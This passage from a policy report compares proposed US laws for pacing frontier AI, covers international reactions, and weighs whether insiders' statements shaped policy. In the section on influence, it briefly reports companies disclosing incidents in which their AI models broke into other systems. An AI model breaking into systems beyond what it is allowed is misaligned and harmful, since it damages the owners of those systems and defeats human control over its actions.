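The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The draft that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published on June 4 would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

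Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors. It covered transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its requirements varied with the developer's size. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". He wanted faster rulemaking, not the option to slow AI that the employees who signed the July statement wanted.

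Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking. The revision remains the least prescriptive of the three Acts because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A company that passed its evaluations could continue development without slowing down.

The MONITOR Act, from California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The bill also resembles what Altman requested in 2023. But a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one while waiting for approval.

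The SAFE AI Act addresses that gap. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published it as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The regulator could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the regulator could use the oversight rule to ban fully automated AI research.

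This is the only one of the three Acts that would let officials "pace" AI in the sense insiders have used the word since July. Officials would still have to decide how to measure capability, which Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan disagreed about.

The draft's timetable is a weakness too. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If each generation of models takes 90 days to build, companies would build six more generations in that time. Until then, the emergency power would have to substitute for the rest of the law, but officials are likely to save it for a crisis.

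Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help all three proposals get a hearing. But the SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer, and any of them would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### China and Europe

China's government did not welcome Amodei's essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him and also reports that Beijing called the proposals part of a "Cold War playbook" ("Cold War tactic" in the headline). It does not name who used the phrase, which is not in the remark it quotes from Guo. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the push for a slowdown a containment strategy.

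Guo's quoted remark doesn't mention slowing down, so it is weak evidence that China would refuse a joint slowdown. Amodei wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. A Chinese official could object to that sentence and still be willing to negotiate about the speed of AI development. Guo's mention of global governance leaves some room for talks, and China had signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

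Trump and the Chinese media each claimed that a slowdown would help the other side, and each claim is true of one version of Amodei's plan. If only democratic countries slowed down, China would catch up. If both sides slowed down equally, China would take longer to catch up. A deal that neither side could dismiss in this way might let China narrow the gap a little in return for inspections, but a president who wants to keep the lead would find that hard to accept.

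Trump has also said that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, as ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported. This answers the July statement more directly than his remarks about slowing down, because the signers had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Preparing those tools would not reduce the country's lead.

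European governments responded to Amodei that halting AI was not an option, Hsiao reports. The EU's AI Act could already affect the pace of development, though lawmakers did not design it to do so. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties add work to each new model but do not cap the pace of development.

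The British government has relied mainly on testing. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to threats such as cyberattacks. Dangers of this kind alarmed Amodei in 2026, but the institute tests models and has no power to delay them.

### What insiders' statements changed

Insiders' influence is clearer in what officials said than in what officials did. Von der Leyen and Sunak repeated the extinction statement word for word. Josh Gottheimer publicly backed the July employee statement a week after it appeared. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, borrowed Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" when he called for a pause on AI models and data centres.

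Policies are harder to trace to insiders' statements, because many were under way before insiders spoke. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and members of the European Parliament were already discussing rules for general-purpose models when the pause letter came out. Britain announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement. The statement may have made the summit seem more urgent, but Sunak's government was already moving in that direction.

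Timing also rules out some insiders' statements as causes of U.S. proposals. Trahan and Obernolte published their draft on the same day as Anthropic's June call for a way to pause, so the call can't have prompted it. They introduced the FRONTIER Act five days before the employee statement. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators was preparing a safety bill by September 10, two days before Amodei's essay. Sanders and Casar announced their plan the week before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's warning gave Sanders a new argument for a bill he already wanted.

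The White House lunch is a more likely case of influence. Within three days of Amodei's essay, Trump was planning to summon the companies' leaders, whose support for a slowdown was the main AI story of that week. The resulting accord includes outside evaluation, which Amodei and Altman had both just promised. But the companies had also disclosed a series of incidents in which their models broke into other systems, and under the accord, companies are to prevent such break-ins. Trump might well have called the meeting over the incidents alone.

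Disclosures about what models can do or have done seem to have influenced the administration more than insiders' opinions about speed. It became a gatekeeper after Anthropic described what Mythos could do, and it banned two models over a specific weakness in their safeguards. But when the heads of three frontier companies backed a slowdown within a day of one another, Trump called the danger a hoax. Officials can act on a security flaw without deciding whether to trust the company's motives, but they have to make that judgment when a company asks for a slowdown.

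The SAFE AI Act is the bill most likely to owe its content to insiders. Amodei's September plan included two of its ideas, evaluators inside companies and a limit on the rate of progress, and Hashim and colleagues call the Act the first bill to deal directly with pacing. Amodei's November essay gave a more detailed speed limit, but it came out only days before the draft, so it can have had little effect. But outside groups were promoting similar ideas, and resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than a quotation. Lawmakers would probably have written a bill about testing without insiders' help, but they would have been less likely to include pacing.

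### Where officials answered a different request

Johnson's reply is the clearest case of an official rejecting something that insiders had not asked for. Asked about Amodei's essay, he ruled out a moratorium, but Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting model training. European governments similarly said that halting AI was not an option. Both treated a request to slow down as a request to stop, which is easier to refuse.

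In September, Trump correctly understood that Amodei was asking for an immediate slowdown, and he said no. People misread his answer when they apply it to the July statement, whose signers asked only for the means to slow down later. Stanciuc's report on Trump's remarks in Ireland presents Amodei's essay and the July statement as support for one position. A reader could easily conclude that more than a thousand employees had requested the slowdown Trump refused, even though one signer, Dawn Song, thought the world might never need one.

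A US president who believes that slowing down would hand the lead to China could still fund research into verification. The country would need that research to check compliance with any future agreement, and it could continue developing AI at full speed in the meantime. Trump has refused the slowdown and rejected global regulation, but that leaves open whether his government would fund verification research.
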